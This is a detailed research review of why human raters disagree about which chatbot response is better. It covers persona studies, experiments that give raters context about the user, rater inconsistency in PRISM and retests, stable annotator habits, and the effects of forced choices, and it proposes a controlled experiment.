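Another approach is to look for someone who would have been better off with the losing response. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used language models to do this. They gave a model a prompt and two responses, told it which response the user had chosen, and asked for a one-sentence description of that user, which they call a persona. They then swapped the labels so that the model had to describe someone who would choose the response the user had rejected.

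In one example, a user asks about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people prefer the simple answer, but a practical user might prefer the less popular one, which also explains how to pack the brownies.

The study tested nine models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024. It used 300 pairs from each of four datasets:

- BeaverTails, which has questions asking for advice;
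- Stanford Human Preferences, which has questions and answers from Reddit;
- Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant;
- a set of memory aids for learning vocabulary.

Balepur and colleagues excluded BeaverTails responses not labeled "safe" and Reddit answers with fewer than ten upvotes to avoid personas such as a user who likes misleading people.

GPT-4o judged each persona by comparing the two responses and picking the one that user would prefer. A persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o picked the intended response. Llama 3.1 405B's personas were accurate 91% of the time, and those for rejected responses were only six percentage points less accurate than those for chosen ones. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of three PhD students in 90% of a sample of 100.

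GPT-4o also compared the two personas for each pair. It rated them about equally good in three of the datasets, but favoured the personas for chosen responses in BeaverTails. Three PhD students then rated 80 BeaverTails personas. They found the personas for chosen and rejected responses about equally plausible as descriptions of real people, but thought the ones for rejected responses would fit slightly fewer users.

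This is roughly what one would expect if a majority vote picks the response that suits the most common type of user. The words in the personas also fit the causes listed above. In BeaverTails, words such as "meticulous" were typical of personas for chosen responses, while "concise" and "to-the-point" were typical of personas for rejected ones, so the two groups differ over verbosity.

The accuracy test is easier than it sounds because each persona had to state what the user prefers as well as what the user is like. For example, GPT-4o could match the persona "The user is direct and to-the-point, preferring concise and specific information sources" by choosing the shorter response. This kind of persona describes a taste as if it were a type of person and adds no fact about the user's situation, so it can't show whether someone would prefer the losing response because of their circumstances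 or their taste.

The same choice can also fit many personas. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The user might want vegetarian options, or might like enthusiasm or brevity. Only the wish for vegetarian options is the sort of need that a rater could get wrong by imagining the wrong person.

A good reason for preferring a response also doesn't make it the best response for that user. When Balepur and colleagues trained a model to tailor its answers to personas, the rejected responses were of little use as examples of good answers, and often made the results worse under the strongest training method. They suspect that the model picked up the faults that had led most people to reject those responses, which suggests that at least some were rejected for poor quality.

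The larger problem for explaining disagreement is that the study used only the winner of each pair, not how the votes split, so a rejected response may have lost narrowly or by a wide margin. If a model can invent a plausible user for nearly every losing response, it can presumably do so for responses that every rater rejected, and the existence of such a user then can't explain why raters split on some pairs and not others.

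The ratings of how many people a persona fits would be more informative. If raters split because they imagine different users, they should split most often when the losing response suits a common kind of user and mostly agree when it suits almost nobody. MultiPref's individual votes would allow that comparison.

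## What happens to agreement when raters are given context

Telling raters who is asking is one way to test whether they disagree because they imagine different users. In the main experiment of this kind, *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), agreement rose by a few percentage points, but part of the rise may have come from the way raters did the task.

### Context as questions and answers

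Malaviya and colleagues wrote the context as a list of follow-up questions with answers, as if the chatbot had questioned the user before responding. For the prompt "Is coffee good for you?", one answer might be that the user has hypertension. Some questions are about the user, such as their age, profession or expertise. Others are about the response, such as how long it should be or whether the user wants a step-by-step overview.

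The team started with 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test language models and kept the 1,881 that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all judged to need more context. The same models wrote about nine questions per prompt, with possible answers, and GPT-4o picked one answer to each question so that together the answers described a consistent user. No real users gave these answers, but when people checked a sample, majorities called about 90% of the answer sets realistic and about 76% of the questions important.

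Six models from 2024 wrote the responses, in three match-ups of similarly ranked models. In the first of three settings, neither the models nor the raters had the context. In the second, only the raters had it. In the third, the models had it too and could tailor their responses. For each match-up and setting, three people recruited online judged each of 100 preference pairs, for a total of 2,700 judgments. They could choose either response or call a tie.

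### How much agreement rose

Malaviya and colleagues define agreement as the share of raters who chose the most common label for a pair of responses, averaged over all pairs. Three raters who agree score 100%, a two-to-one vote scores 67%, and a three-way split (one vote for each response and one for a tie) scores 33%. With three raters, random votes alone would average 63% if all three options were equally likely, and 75% if nobody ever chose a tie. This measure therefore can't be compared directly with the agreement between two raters discussed earlier.

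The published figures are enough to work out how the votes split. The win rates leave out pairs with no majority, so the percentages show how many there were. The agreement figures then determine how many votes were unanimous. This calculation counts ties as votes. The paper labels its main agreement figures as excluding ties, but each one matches a whole number of votes out of 300, as it would if every vote counted.

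| Match-up | Who had the context | Agreement | Unanimous | Two to one | Three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 70.7% | 30 | 52 | 18 |
| | Raters | 75.0% | 32 | 61 | 7 |
| | Raters and models | 76.0% | 37 | 54 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 66.0% | 18 | 62 | 20 |
| | Raters | 71.3% | 29 | 56 | 15 |
| | Raters and models | 74.7% | 34 | 56 | 10 |
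| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 71.3% | 29 | 56 | 15 |
| | Raters | 74.0% | 32 | 58 | 10 |
| | Raters and models | 74.3% | 36 | 51 | 13 |

Agreement rose in every match-up, but only one of the six gains was statistically significant, an 8.7-point rise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B when both the raters and the models had the context. With 100 pairs per setting, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points, so a gain has to reach about 6 points to be significant. Across the three match-ups combined, agreement was 69.3% without context, 73.4% when only the raters had it, and 75.0% when the models had it too. The first gain, of 4.1 points, has a standard error of about 1.7 if the pairs are treated as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall rise.

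But the rise is small. Two raters of the same pair gave the same label 45% of the time without context and 50% with it. If all three options are equally likely, those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.17 and 0.26, and both would be lower if ties were less common than the other choices. Giving raters the context therefore removed about a tenth of their disagreements. Three models had picked out these prompts as needing context, so the effect on ordinary prompts is presumably smaller. At least one rater dissented on 74% of pairs without context, and on 69% when all three raters had read the same description of the user.

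Raters with context also agreed more often that neither response was better. Across the three match-ups, a majority called a tie on 18 of 300 pairs without context, on 35 when raters had it and on 45 when the models did too. The number of pairs on which a majority preferred one of the responses stayed about the same, at 229, 233 and 223. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people have no clear preference when both responses use the context well. When only the raters have it, they may also call a tie because both responses ignore it equally.

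If raters had been imagining different users, a shared description of the user should have led more of them to choose the same response. That may have happened in the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, where majorities for one response rose from 73 to 85 when raters had the context. It didn't happen in the other two comparisons.

### What else could have raised agreement

Raters with context also followed a different procedure. Before giving an overall preference, they checked both responses against every answer in the list, about 19 checks for an average prompt. Raters without context gave their overall preference without these checks. The checklist focused the raters who used it on the same features and probably made them read more carefully. Either effect could raise agreement even if all the raters had already been imagining the same user.

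The LLM judges show how much such a procedure can matter. Five of them compared each pair, and with context their agreement rose by 3 to 11 points, with all six gains significant. But their instructions also changed, from choosing the better response to choosing the one that "incorporates more of the constraints from the context", which is close to counting. Majority votes for a tie fell from 6–8% to under 1%. The agreement scores are also less impressive than they look. Five judges choosing at random between two responses would average 69% on this measure, and the LLM judges scored 64% to 73% without context.

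Malaviya and colleagues also looked separately at pairs in which one response met more of the listed constraints than the other. Human agreement on these pairs was between 77% and 83%. The published table compares these rates with baselines of 68%, 64% and 73%, but those are the LLM judges' baselines, apparently copied by mistake. Against the human baselines of 71%, 66% and 71%, the gains range from 10.7 to 13.4 points instead of from 8.8 to 15.4.

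Even the corrected gains are too high, because the baseline covers all 100 pairs, while the figures with context cover only the pairs where the checklist favours one side. Some of those pairs may have been easy to judge without context. A fair baseline would be the agreement on the same pairs before raters knew anything about the user.

Some of the answers in the context also stated the length or format the user wanted, which can settle even disagreements about taste. The published results don't separate these answers from those about the user's profession or expertise.

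Raters also wrote down their reasons, which GPT-4o sorted into surface reasons (clarity, conciseness, style, tone or length) and content reasons (relevance, correctness, completeness, level of detail or adherence to the context). With context, the share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points for both people and LLM judges. Malaviya and colleagues take this as support for their view that evaluators fall back on style when they don't know what the user needs. That may be true, but at least some of the fall results from the study's design. Adherence to the context counts as a content reason, and raters without context couldn't cite it. Raters who have just completed a checklist of constraints are also likely to write about constraints.

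### Which model wins

If missing context distorts raters' choices, supplying it could change which model wins. The table gives the percentage of majority votes won by the first and second model in each match-up, and the rest are ties.

| Match-up | Judged by | No context | Context for raters | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
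| | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

The middle setting tests the raters better, because they judged the same kind of response as in the first setting and only their own information had changed. No human ranking reversed there, though Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9, mostly because ties became more common. Two human rankings reversed in the last setting, but the responses had changed too. Those reversals probably reflect how well each model used the context, and they are close to what chance could produce, since each figure is based on fewer than 80 decided pairs.

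LLM judges reversed two rankings in the middle setting and turned a near draw between Claude and Llama into a lead for Llama. A developer would conclude from the LLM judgments that context overturns rankings, but from the human judgments that it mostly adds ties. Human votes on individual pairs could still have changed without affecting the totals. For example, if context moved ten votes from GPT-4o to Gemini and ten others the opposite way, the win rates would stay the same.

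Malaviya and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default responses, given to prompts that contained no information about the user, suited different kinds of user. The responses suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts, and people in Western cultures and on middle or high incomes better than others. We would expect this pattern if raters had mostly imagined such users when judging responses for GPT-4o's training, but the text it learned from could have had the same effect. Gemini's ratings are also uncertain. People rated the responses for three of the same attributes, and their scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income.

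### Descriptions that decide the answer

Context has a far larger effect when a dataset's designers choose responses whose ranking depends on it. Pitis and colleagues built such a dataset, RPR ("reasonable preference reversal"). They started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good responses and two criteria, each favoring a different response. It then wrote a scenario for each criterion, describing the user's situation without naming the criterion. The pineapple pizza essays come from this dataset, and their scenarios are the nutrition class and the business competition.

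GPT-4 Turbo also screened the results and was told to reject any case where the preference wasn't clear. About 11,000 prompts remained, each with both of its contexts. Pitis and colleagues then judged 100 pairs with a criterion and another 100 with a scenario, without seeing the labels. Their choices matched the dataset's label 97% of the time with a criterion and 95% with a scenario.

Unlike the agreement rates above, these figures compare a person with the label rather than with another person. If two raters each matched the label 95% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree with each other about 90% of the time. The judges had also designed the dataset and knew what kind of contrast to look for. They didn't repeat the test without context, but all nine models they tested that way matched the labels about half the time, as expected by chance.

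RPR shows that a sentence or two about the user can make the choice between two evenly matched responses nearly certain. It also shows that people can judge what a user needs almost as well from a scenario describing the situation as from the criterion itself. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell more, from 90% with criteria to 75% with scenarios. But the dataset can't show how often context would settle real preference pairs this clearly, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the responses to fit the contexts.

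It also leaves out much of what raters disagree about. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to avoid "overly superficial" criteria such as level of detail or simplicity, so the results provide little evidence about verbosity, the most common cause of diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

A description of the user can also reverse choices between responses that weren't written to produce that effect. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people informally try models on their own tasks and judge the responses by their own standards. To imitate it, they had LLM judges compare models on short Python exercises from the point of view of a described user. One comparison was between two 2025 models, GPT-5.1 and the smaller, open-weight gpt-oss-20b. On the exercises' original wording, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons when the judges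 took the part of a beginner and 91% when they took that of an advanced developer.

Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often gave concise solutions while gpt-oss-20b wrote long, tutor-like ones, which explains the reversal. This is close to the case of the novice and the expert who need opposite answers, and it shows that if all raters imagined the same user, the choice of user could decide which of two models looks better. However, the judges were models, and the user descriptions include tastes as well as facts. The advanced developer, for example, prefers "minimal guidance and concise outputs", which comes close to specifying which model should win.

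### Disagreement that survives a description

In other studies, people knew a good deal about the user and still disagreed. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants set aside a remembered preference when the situation calls for it. In one case, a user who loves very spicy food asks "What should I order?" while either eating alone or sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. The candidate replies are a fiery hot pot, a medium-hot one, a mild noodle soup and an off-topic remark about pizza delivery.

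Two annotators independently judged 400 such situations. They agreed 99% of the time on whether the user's preference should guide the answer, with a kappa of 0.985. They also marked every reply they found acceptable, but chose exactly the same set in only 62% of situations. One annotator might think a medium-hot dish is mild enough for the companion, and the other might not. Both know who is eating and why the heat matters, so they disagree about how well the reply meets a need they agree on.

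The 62% overstates the disagreement, because two sets match only if all four judgments match. On single replies the annotators agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. If agreement on each reply were independent, that rate would produce matching sets about 59% of the time. A kappa of 0.73 is also well above the kappas for unfiltered preference labels, although accepting or rejecting a reply is easier than choosing between two good ones. One of the four replies was always off-topic, and if the annotators never disagreed about that one, they agreed about 84% of the time on the other three.

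Raters can also still disagree about format when they have context. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a user's stored preferences an assistant should follow in formal messages, such as a letter to a tax agent or a bank's loan officer. Three of the researchers independently judged whether preferences such as a humorous tone or bold text were appropriate for each recipient and task. They were unanimous in 94.3% of cases and discarded the rest. Their example of a discarded case is a distinctive formatting style that some annotators thought made a message easier to read and others thought unsuitable for formal communication.

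In such a case the annotators knew the recipient, the purpose and the user's own wishes, but they disagreed about what formal writing allows, so more facts about the user seem unlikely to settle the matter. The 5.7% doesn't show how common these disputes are elsewhere, because the team had already dropped 10 of 49 possible contexts in which judgments varied too much. One of these was negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. Some of the format disputes that Zhang and colleagues found are probably of the same kind.

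Raters can also have trouble using a description of the user. To check their LLM judges, Itzhak and colleagues asked six graduate students to compare responses on behalf of a novice or an advanced developer. When the responses answered the original exercises, two students agreed on the overall winner 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. When the responses answered exercises rewritten in the user's voice and with that user's requests, agreement fell to 40% and kappa to −0.17, even though the students knew more about what the user wanted.

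In interviews afterwards, several of the raters said they had skimmed the longest responses. They also found it hard to tell whether a response satisfied a technical request they didn't share or fully understand, such as a request for a particular analysis of an algorithm's running time. A description of the user can stop a rater from imagining the wrong user, but the rater may still misjudge what the actual user would prefer, especially if the description adds requirements the rater can't assess.

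The fall to 40% rests on very little data. All six students rated two shared items, and the counts imply that one of these was a rewritten exercise. Six raters form 15 pairs, so about 15 of the 24 comparisons behind the 40% seem to come from that exercise. The researchers call the result for rewritten prompts inconclusive. They had selected items on which their LLM judges agreed, so the 94% may be higher than it would be for typical exercises. The students always had a description of the user, so neither figure measures how often they would have agreed without one.

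### An experiment that would isolate context

None of these studies separates the effect of knowing the user from the effects of everything else that came with that knowledge. A better experiment would keep the responses fixed and randomly assign raters to one of five groups.

| Group | What its raters receive | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt and the two responses | Baseline |
| 2 | A checklist about the responses, with no facts about the user | Careful reading and shared criteria |
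| 3 | A description of the user, with no checklist | Context alone |
| 4 | The description and the checklist | Both together, as in *Contextualized Evaluations* |
| 5 | Descriptions of different users, with no checklist | Whether votes follow the described user |

The difference between groups 1 and 3 would be the effect of context alone. If agreement rose nearly as much in group 2 as in group 4, the checklist would explain most of the increase that Malaviya and colleagues found.

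Group 5 controls for the possibility that any description might increase agreement just by making raters slow down and think. Half of the group would read that a nurse is asking about a drug dose, and the other half that a worried parent is. If raters use the description, the two halves should favour different responses whenever those users have opposite needs, and the group as a whole should agree less than group 3. If a description only makes raters more careful, group 5 should agree about as often as group 3.

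The user descriptions should leave out the wanted length, format and style, and ideally the people who wrote the prompts would provide them. An invented user may be someone no rater would have imagined, such as the coffee drinker with hypertension, and agreement about that person's needs wouldn't explain why the raters had disagreed before. The preference pairs should also be ones on which raters are known to have disagreed, such as the diverging pairs in MultiPref, so that there is disagreement for the context to remove.

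Such an experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. If votes varied as much as they did in the 2024 study, it would need about 440 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain. It should report how often two raters agree, corrected for chance, and count agreement on a tie separately from agreement on a winner. Some raters in group 1 should also judge the same pairs twice, to show how much of the disagreement comes from raters reversing their own choices.

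## Other explanations: unstable judgments, fixed tastes and forced choices

People who judge answers to their own questions know who the user is, so if they contradict themselves or one another, the reason can't be that they imagined the wrong user. Two studies collected such judgments, which give a rough idea of how much disagreement would remain if every rater knew who was asking.

### Contradictory scores in PRISM

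For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, most of whom then talked with language models from 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered the first message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In later turns, the participant scored two responses at a time, both from the model they had scored highest in the first turn.

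Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. Of the 683 pairs of scores they found, 136 (19.9%) were at least 15 points apart. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello".

These raters were the users, so they didn't have to imagine what someone else wanted. Some may have had a different problem, which is that they had no real need for an answer. They were paid to hold conversations, and someone who types "Hello" to complete a task has no purpose that a reply could serve well or badly.

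The 19.9% inconsistency rate is weaker evidence of unstable judgment than it looks. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the two responses differed, so the rater may have liked one better. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. That fits an overall rate of 20% only if the more consistent half of the raters supplied nearly two thirds of the pairs.

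For a stricter test, the team kept only the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. They sorted these by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The rater has no preference to report | A correct answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The rater forms a view on the spot, and different considerations come to mind each time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
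| Measurement artifact | 4 | The rater misread or misused the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The rater cares about the question but hasn't reached a firm view | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. The 25 cases are 57% of the table, but this share can't be applied to all of PRISM's scores, because every case was sampled for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges a person could plausibly have a preference about. They decided that greetings and thanks gave no basis for one, so they classified all 18 cases with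 such content as non-attitudes. The geocache scores could equally have come from someone who didn't read the answer the second time.

Many of the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as ratings made on different occasions were probably rated side by side, and these look more like carelessness than like people changing their minds. After the first turn, PRISM showed people two responses from the same model, so when a model produced the same text twice, the participant scored two identical responses together. One published case, with scores of 100 and 50, has the prompt "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which few people would type word for word in two conversations. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, so some participants may have left one of the two sliders near the middle once they saw that the responses were the same.

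Kirk and colleagues had looked at duplicates themselves, without selecting for inconsistency. They found 44 cases (by coincidence the same number) in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, nearly always because several models had given identical answers to a single message. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median difference of 1 point. So people are mostly consistent when they score identical texts together, with a few large exceptions. PRISM provides very little evidence about whether they would give the same score a week later.

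In PluriHarms, the second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. About 36% of the ratings for near-duplicate prompts differed by 15 points or more, but that includes prompts the researchers thought should get different ratings. For prompts they considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

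Raters' guesses about the user could explain some of this, because PluriHarms raters judge prompts that somebody else might send. A rater might picture a saboteur sending one wording and an engineering student sending the other. The raters also rate harm, which isn't the same as choosing the better of two responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters make the overall harm ratings more lenient, in addition to adding random noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings could also arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

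### How much disagreement could instability explain?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) included a retest with a delay between the two judgments. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored facts about the participant. Recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, wrote the answers. The instructions were to judge purely by "which response you would prefer to receive as a user".

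Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called the response "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs, that difference could be chance.

If all pairs are equally hard, 68% retest agreement means that a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for agreement between two raters. Two raters who had identical preferences, imagined the same user and were as inconsistent as these ten people would also agree only 68% of the time, because comparing their answers is statistically the same as comparing one person's answers on two different days. This holds even if some pairs are harder than others. Raters usually agree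 about 65% of the time. So if ordinary raters were this inconsistent, instability would account for 32 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement, leaving 3 for all stable differences, including those in taste and in the users they imagine.

This comparison is weak evidence for such a remarkable result because it sets one small study beside a figure from other people, other prompts and the models of 2023. The margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points if all 75 comparisons are independent, and probably larger because they came from only ten people. Participants had preferred one response in all 75 pairs the first time, so anyone who answered "about the same" three days later counted as inconsistent without having reversed their choice. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If the repeats had the same share, people who chose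 a side both times chose the same one about 83% of the time.

The table shows how much the conclusion depends on which retest figure applies. The last column is the 35% disagreement between raters minus the rate at which a person disagrees with their own earlier judgments.

| Retest figure | Same answer twice | Usual answer given | Disagreement left for stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" choices | 59% | 71% | None |
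| All 75 repeats | 68% | 80% | 3 points |
| "Much better" choices | 74% | 85% | 9 points |
| All repeats, leaving out an assumed 18% of ties | 83% | 91% | 18 points |

Under the last assumption, stable differences would account for about half of the disagreement, so differences in the users that annotators imagine could still explain much of it. Comparing figures from separate studies can only show that instability might be large enough to matter.

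The ten returning participants agreed with themselves 68% of the time, but this can't be a general limit on human agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time.

The paper treats the 71.4% as a practical upper bound on how well any model trained on the labels could predict them, which is too pessimistic. Two experts can disagree because either gives the less common answer, but a model that always predicts the more common answer is wrong only when the one expert it is compared with gives the less common one. If all pairs are equally hard, such a model would be right 83% of the time. The limit falls to 71.4% only if the experts are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the rest.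 The model in the paper reached 65.7%, so by this estimate it has more room to improve than the paper suggests.

People seem to be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order, every new score was within one point of the old one. This isn't directly comparable to the memory study, which counted a one-point change, such as from "slightly better" to "about the same", as a failure.

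### What a retest can't show

A defender of the imagined-user explanation could reply that a rater may imagine a different user on each occasion, so some of the instability in ordinary preference labels could come from missing context.

This reply doesn't work as well for the memory study, where the participants had asked the questions themselves, but it still applies in part. One of the published queries comes from someone with a presentation due "tomorrow afternoon" who wants to know when to work on it. A deadline like that would have passed by a retest three days later. The participant would have to recall what they had needed, or imagine being in that position again, and might do so differently each time.

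The other reply is that raters whose choices never change may be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If someone writes that their dog has died and asks what to do, the first rater might prefer an answer about burial and cremation, and the second might prefer one that mostly offers sympathy. Both would make the same choice next week and pass every consistency test, yet they may not disagree about the responses themselves.

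A retest can't distinguish such raters from people with fixed tastes, or identify a rater who always imagines the same user. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria and checking statistically whether groups of people treat the same item differently.

Dropping inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for the clearest non-attitudes, would remove some careless people. It would also remove thoughtful raters who imagine a different user each time, while keeping raters who always assume the user is a beginner.

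### Habits that carry over to new items

If raters have fixed tastes, their behaviour on one set of items should help predict their behaviour on another. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the *VariErr NLI* data, in which four annotators each labelled the same 500 sentence pairs and explained their labels. The annotators agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.31 and 0.41, and they differed in how often they used each label. One chose "neutral" more than anyone else, and another chose "contradiction" most often.

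The researchers converted each label and explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and removed the part that overlapped with the sentences under discussion. They then trained a classifier on half of the items to identify which annotator wrote an explanation, and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified the right annotator 57% of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of fifty explanations.

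So the annotators had habits that carried over to sentences the classifier had never seen. These habits are hard to see in one answer because the text mostly reflects the subject of the sentences, but the subjects average out over fifty answers.

Sentence pairs have no user, so these four annotators can't have differed because they imagined different users. People who have lasting habits in this task probably keep them when they compare chatbot responses.

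But the classifier identifies people partly by how they write. Simple style features, such as the length of an explanation and how often it contains words like "might", were enough to identify the annotator half the time. Two people could write very differently and still prefer the same responses. A direct test would check whether an annotator's past choices predict their choices on new preference pairs better than everybody else's choices do.

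PRISM has some evidence closer to actual preferences. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which at least two people sent the same prompt and received the same response. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35.4 points, about six times the 5.8-point average when one person scored duplicates. Three people asked whether God exists and received the one-word answer "yes", which they scored 71, 17 and 17.

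This comparison exaggerates how much of the difference is taste. Each person usually gave their duplicate scores at the same moment, while different people scored at different times and may use the slider differently. Someone who gives low scores to everything can still prefer the same response as a more generous rater. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a low scorer is harsh or is served badly by the models.

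The three people who asked about God were also three different users. A believer who wants reassurance and a student who wants the main arguments would score the answer for different reasons, and each could be right about what they needed. These differences remain even when nobody has to guess about the user, because users want different things. If paid raters had judged the "yes" for these users, the same differences might have appeared as disagreement about an imagined user.

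Agreement among the experts who compared research reports also varied by subject. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Differences in taste would produce this pattern. So would missing context, since advice about daily life depends more on the user's circumstances. Legal claims are also easier to check, which would have the same effect.

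### Choices between acceptable responses

Raters may also split because they see little to choose between the two responses but have to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues, whose proof about forced choices came up earlier, call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating. Guerdan and colleagues trace a forced vote back through three steps. Each rater has a set of answers that they would endorse after careful thought. Lapses of attention then change what some raters report. Finally, anyone who still endorses more than one answer has to pick one. In symbols:

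observed votes = F(Eθ)

Here θ lists the share of raters with each set of acceptable answers, E contains the probability of each kind of lapse, and F contains the probability of picking each answer from a given set.

Suppose 40% of raters find only response A acceptable, 20% find only B acceptable, and 40% would accept either. If one in ten raters in the first two groups marks the other response by mistake, 38% of all raters mark A and 22% mark B, not counting the 40% who would accept either. If those 40% choose at random, A wins the vote by 58 to 42. If they all choose B, perhaps because it is longer, B wins by 62 to 38, although nobody's opinion of the responses has changed.

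Forced choices can also hide a lot of agreement. Without the mistakes, the coin-toss vote is 60 to 40, and two raters picked at random cast the same vote 52% of the time, barely more than chance. But 84% of the time there is at least one response that both accept, because they conflict only when one insists on A and the other on B.

The undecided raters would also look unstable. If they toss a new coin at a retest, half of them will change their vote, and retest agreement for the whole group will fall to 80% even though no rater's opinion has changed. Forced choices and unstable judgments are therefore hard to tell apart in datasets that don't allow ties, and adding their shares of the disagreement together could count the same disagreement twice.

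Guerdan and colleagues assume that every rater makes errors at the same rate and breaks ties in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for preference pairs, since some raters will break ties by a weak taste, such as one for short answers.

Researchers have to let raters call a tie to see how often they disagree about whether one response is better at all. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) allowed ties. Six people compared 120 pairs of answers from recent models, and the researchers kept the five who agreed best. In 63% of the disagreements among those five, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

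So the two people favoured opposite responses in only 37 of every 100 disagreements. If the rules had banned ties and people had tossed a coin instead, about half of the other 63 would also have become opposite votes, for a total of 68 or 69. The ban would have caused nearly half of those, and pairs that both people called a tie would have added more opposite votes. The sample is small, with 20 prompts and five people, and leaving out the sixth person raised the agreement. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that forced choices can produce a large share of split votes.

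In their study of Malaysian prompts, Chua and colleagues asked three people to judge whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. Each person could accept any number of the responses, and accepted more than one in 70% of these judgments. The researchers then worked out which response would win each of the 107 prompts if only the most widely accepted one counted.

| Response | Times accepted, out of 321 | Prompts where at least two of three people accepted it | Prompts won |
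|---|---|---|---|
| A | 212 | 79 | 57 |
| B | 220 | 80 | 36 |
| C | 193 | 73 | 14 |

A has four times as many wins as C, but people accepted all three at similar rates, and accepted B slightly more often than A. For a question about using the Malay language in a private company, all three people accepted a practical answer and two also accepted one about national identity, but only the practical answer counts as a win.

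The 57–36–14 split depends a good deal on how the analysis handled ties. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more responses tied for first place, and Chua and colleagues say only that the choice among them may be arbitrary. Many programs pick the first item listed when several tie. If the program used here did so, A won every tie it was part of and C won none, which would explain how A won 21 more prompts than B despite having fewer acceptances.

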